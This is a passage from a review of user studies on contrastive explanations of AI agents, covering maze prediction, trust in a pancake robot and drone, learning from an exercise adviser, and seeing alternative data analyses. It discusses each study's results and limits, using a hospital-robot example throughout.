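In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) asked people to predict how an agent would move through a maze. Participants first memorised the rule of a player called Alice, who goes up from the lower half of the maze, down from the upper half, and stays put if blocked. They then used two kinds of decision tree, a diagram of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The complete trees always named the agent's move, while some branches of the contrastive trees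 ended in "same as Alice".

Of 87 people, 51 passed the practice questions. Each made eight predictions, four with each kind of tree. Small trees had four or five endings and large ones had nine or ten.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Rated easier | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No clear difference | Complete | 86% | 80% |
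| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Small | No clear difference | No clear difference | 84% | 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No clear difference | 90% | 80% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The contrastive trees were never clearly better, even when they were half the size. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that people found it tiring to keep Alice's rule in mind.

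Narayanan and colleagues generated the rules for this study's agent at random, so it wasn't a planner and had no goal or reason to prefer one move to another. "Same as Alice" is shorthand for what that agent does, but an answer to the nurse has to explain why an agent acted as it did. The result is still a useful warning about answers that rely on the nurse's memory. "The same as yesterday's route, except at the lift" is short, but it helps only someone who remembers yesterday's route.

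### Trust with and without an explanation

Winikoff tested his contrastive explanations on people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. At the end, everyone saw a full and a contrastive explanation for each scenario and said which they preferred.

People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation answered why the robot didn't toss the pancake instead, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suspects that few participants had tossing in mind. If he is right, the explanation was accurate but answered a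 question that most of them didn't have.

The median trust ratings, out of 5, were:

| | Full explanation | No explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.0 | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Drone | 3.17 | 3.5 | 3.67 |

Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. In two scenarios, people who saw no explanation were more confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read a full one.

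Winikoff analysed 104 of 161 responses. He excluded 27 people because their answers to two sets of questions about trust didn't agree, which is a little worrying because trust was also one of the main outcomes. He regards both systems as trustworthy, so he counts higher trust as a benefit. That is fair for these scenarios, but an explanation that raised trust in a robot with an out-of-date map would do harm.

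### Learning from the contrast and following bad advice

An explanation might also teach people to make better decisions themselves. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* with 628 people who chose exercises for fictional characters. One character is a 62-year-old who wants more strength and flexibility and likes to exercise indoors in a group. The AI suggests pilates. In its contrastive explanation, it adds that many people would choose resistance training, which builds more muscle but does less for flexibility.

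Buçinca and colleagues found such foils by training a model on non-experts' choices to predict the mistake a typical person would make. Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with one of five kinds of help, then five more alone. Each question had seven exercises to choose from. The researchers measured learning by scores on the last five questions, adjusted for how well participants had done at the start.

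| Help with the 14 questions | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 57% | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 56% | 47% |

People learned significantly more from a contrast with the predicted mistake than from reasons for the AI's choice alone. The gain was 8 percentage points, less than half a question out of five, and the test came straight after the practice. Contrasts with the predicted mistake did only slightly better than contrasts with a random alternative, and the difference could be due to chance. People who received a contrast with their own first choice learned no more than those who received one with the predicted mistake, even though their own choice should have been the ideal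 foil. They also felt less competent and less free to decide.

The contrast didn't make people less likely to follow bad advice. The AI was wrong on four of the 14 questions, and people followed its wrong suggestions 58% of the time whether they saw a contrast with the predicted mistake or only reasons for the AI's choice. Across all the groups with AI help, people got 14% of these questions right, compared with 29% for people without help.

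Buçinca and colleagues point out that when the AI's suggestion was wrong, the alternative it was contrasted with was wrong too, so people were weighing two poor options. The explanations for these questions would also have failed a replanning check. The program chose the wrong suggestion by predicting what untrained people would pick, but based its reasons on an expert's priorities, so changing those priorities wouldn't have changed the suggestion.

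This adviser was a simulation that made one recommendation at a time and didn't plan a sequence of actions. Its explanations were about exercise, not how it had reached its recommendation. A nurse who learned from the hospital robot in this way might become better at choosing routes without understanding the robot any better.

### Seeing the paths an agent didn't take

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied a language-model agent that analyses data. Such an agent has to make choices the user never specified, such as which statistical model to use, and different reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions.

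The 48 participants knew some statistics but weren't experts. Each considered two questions: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and what determines which monkeys win fights. For one question they saw a single analysis with an extreme result, and for the other they saw three or nine analyses, with the choices behind each. They stated what they believed before and after seeing the analyses.

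The study measured how far people moved from their original belief towards an extreme result, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). People who saw several analyses moved 0.28 less (a standardised effect of −0.63), and their final beliefs were probably closer to the middle of the range. They also spent over two minutes longer and found the task harder. Showing nine analyses helped only slightly more than showing three.

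Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 48 participants what they would try next, and only six named a specific alternative, such as another statistical model. People can ask a contrastive question only if they can think of a B. For example, a nurse who doesn't know about the ward route won't ask why the robot didn't use it.

The study's set-up favoured the idea. The single analysis was always the highest or lowest of the set, so the others had plenty of room to move people away from that extreme. Human experts designed the alternatives, and the agent only carried them out. Participants could open the reasons for each choice and the trade-offs between the options, but the display didn't show which analysis the agent preferred, and two participants said they wanted to know.

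### How far the results conflict

None of these last four studies tests an agent that computes its actions from rewards. Winikoff's agents come closest because they pursue goals, but they choose among plans that programmers wrote. The explanations of the trip to the airport come from a planning model with probabilities and costs, but that study compares short explanations with long ones and doesn't test contrastive answers against plain ones. The experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues gives more direct evidence about reward-based planners. Its 99 participants judged a robot's routes more accurately when they also saw alternatives and trade-offs.

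Some of the disagreement arises because the studies use "contrast" to mean different things. Narayanan and colleagues' contrast made people recall another agent's rule, which unsurprisingly slowed them down. Buçinca and colleagues' contrast stated both options in full and gave the reason for choosing between them, so it makes sense that people learned from it. An answer to the nurse should be more like the second, explaining both routes and the risk of a collision.

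The results on reliance are harder to reconcile. Alternatives reduced people's reliance on an extreme analysis but not on bad exercise advice. One likely reason is that the data-analysis agent gave results for each alternative, which people could compare, whereas the exercise adviser mentioned an alternative only to argue against it. Sukkerd and colleagues' participants also received figures for each alternative and could check them against their own priorities. But the alternatives also differed in quality, so no single study isolates the cause.

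Trust in the hospital robot should rise when its model is right and fall when it is wrong, so trust ratings can't show whether its answers help. An engineer should instead test the answers on nurses in both situations. Some nurses would hear about the trolleys while the trolleys were still at the ward door, and others after the hospital had moved them. All the nurses could go and look. If the answer helps, the first group will leave the robot in the corridor, and the second will report that its map is out of date.
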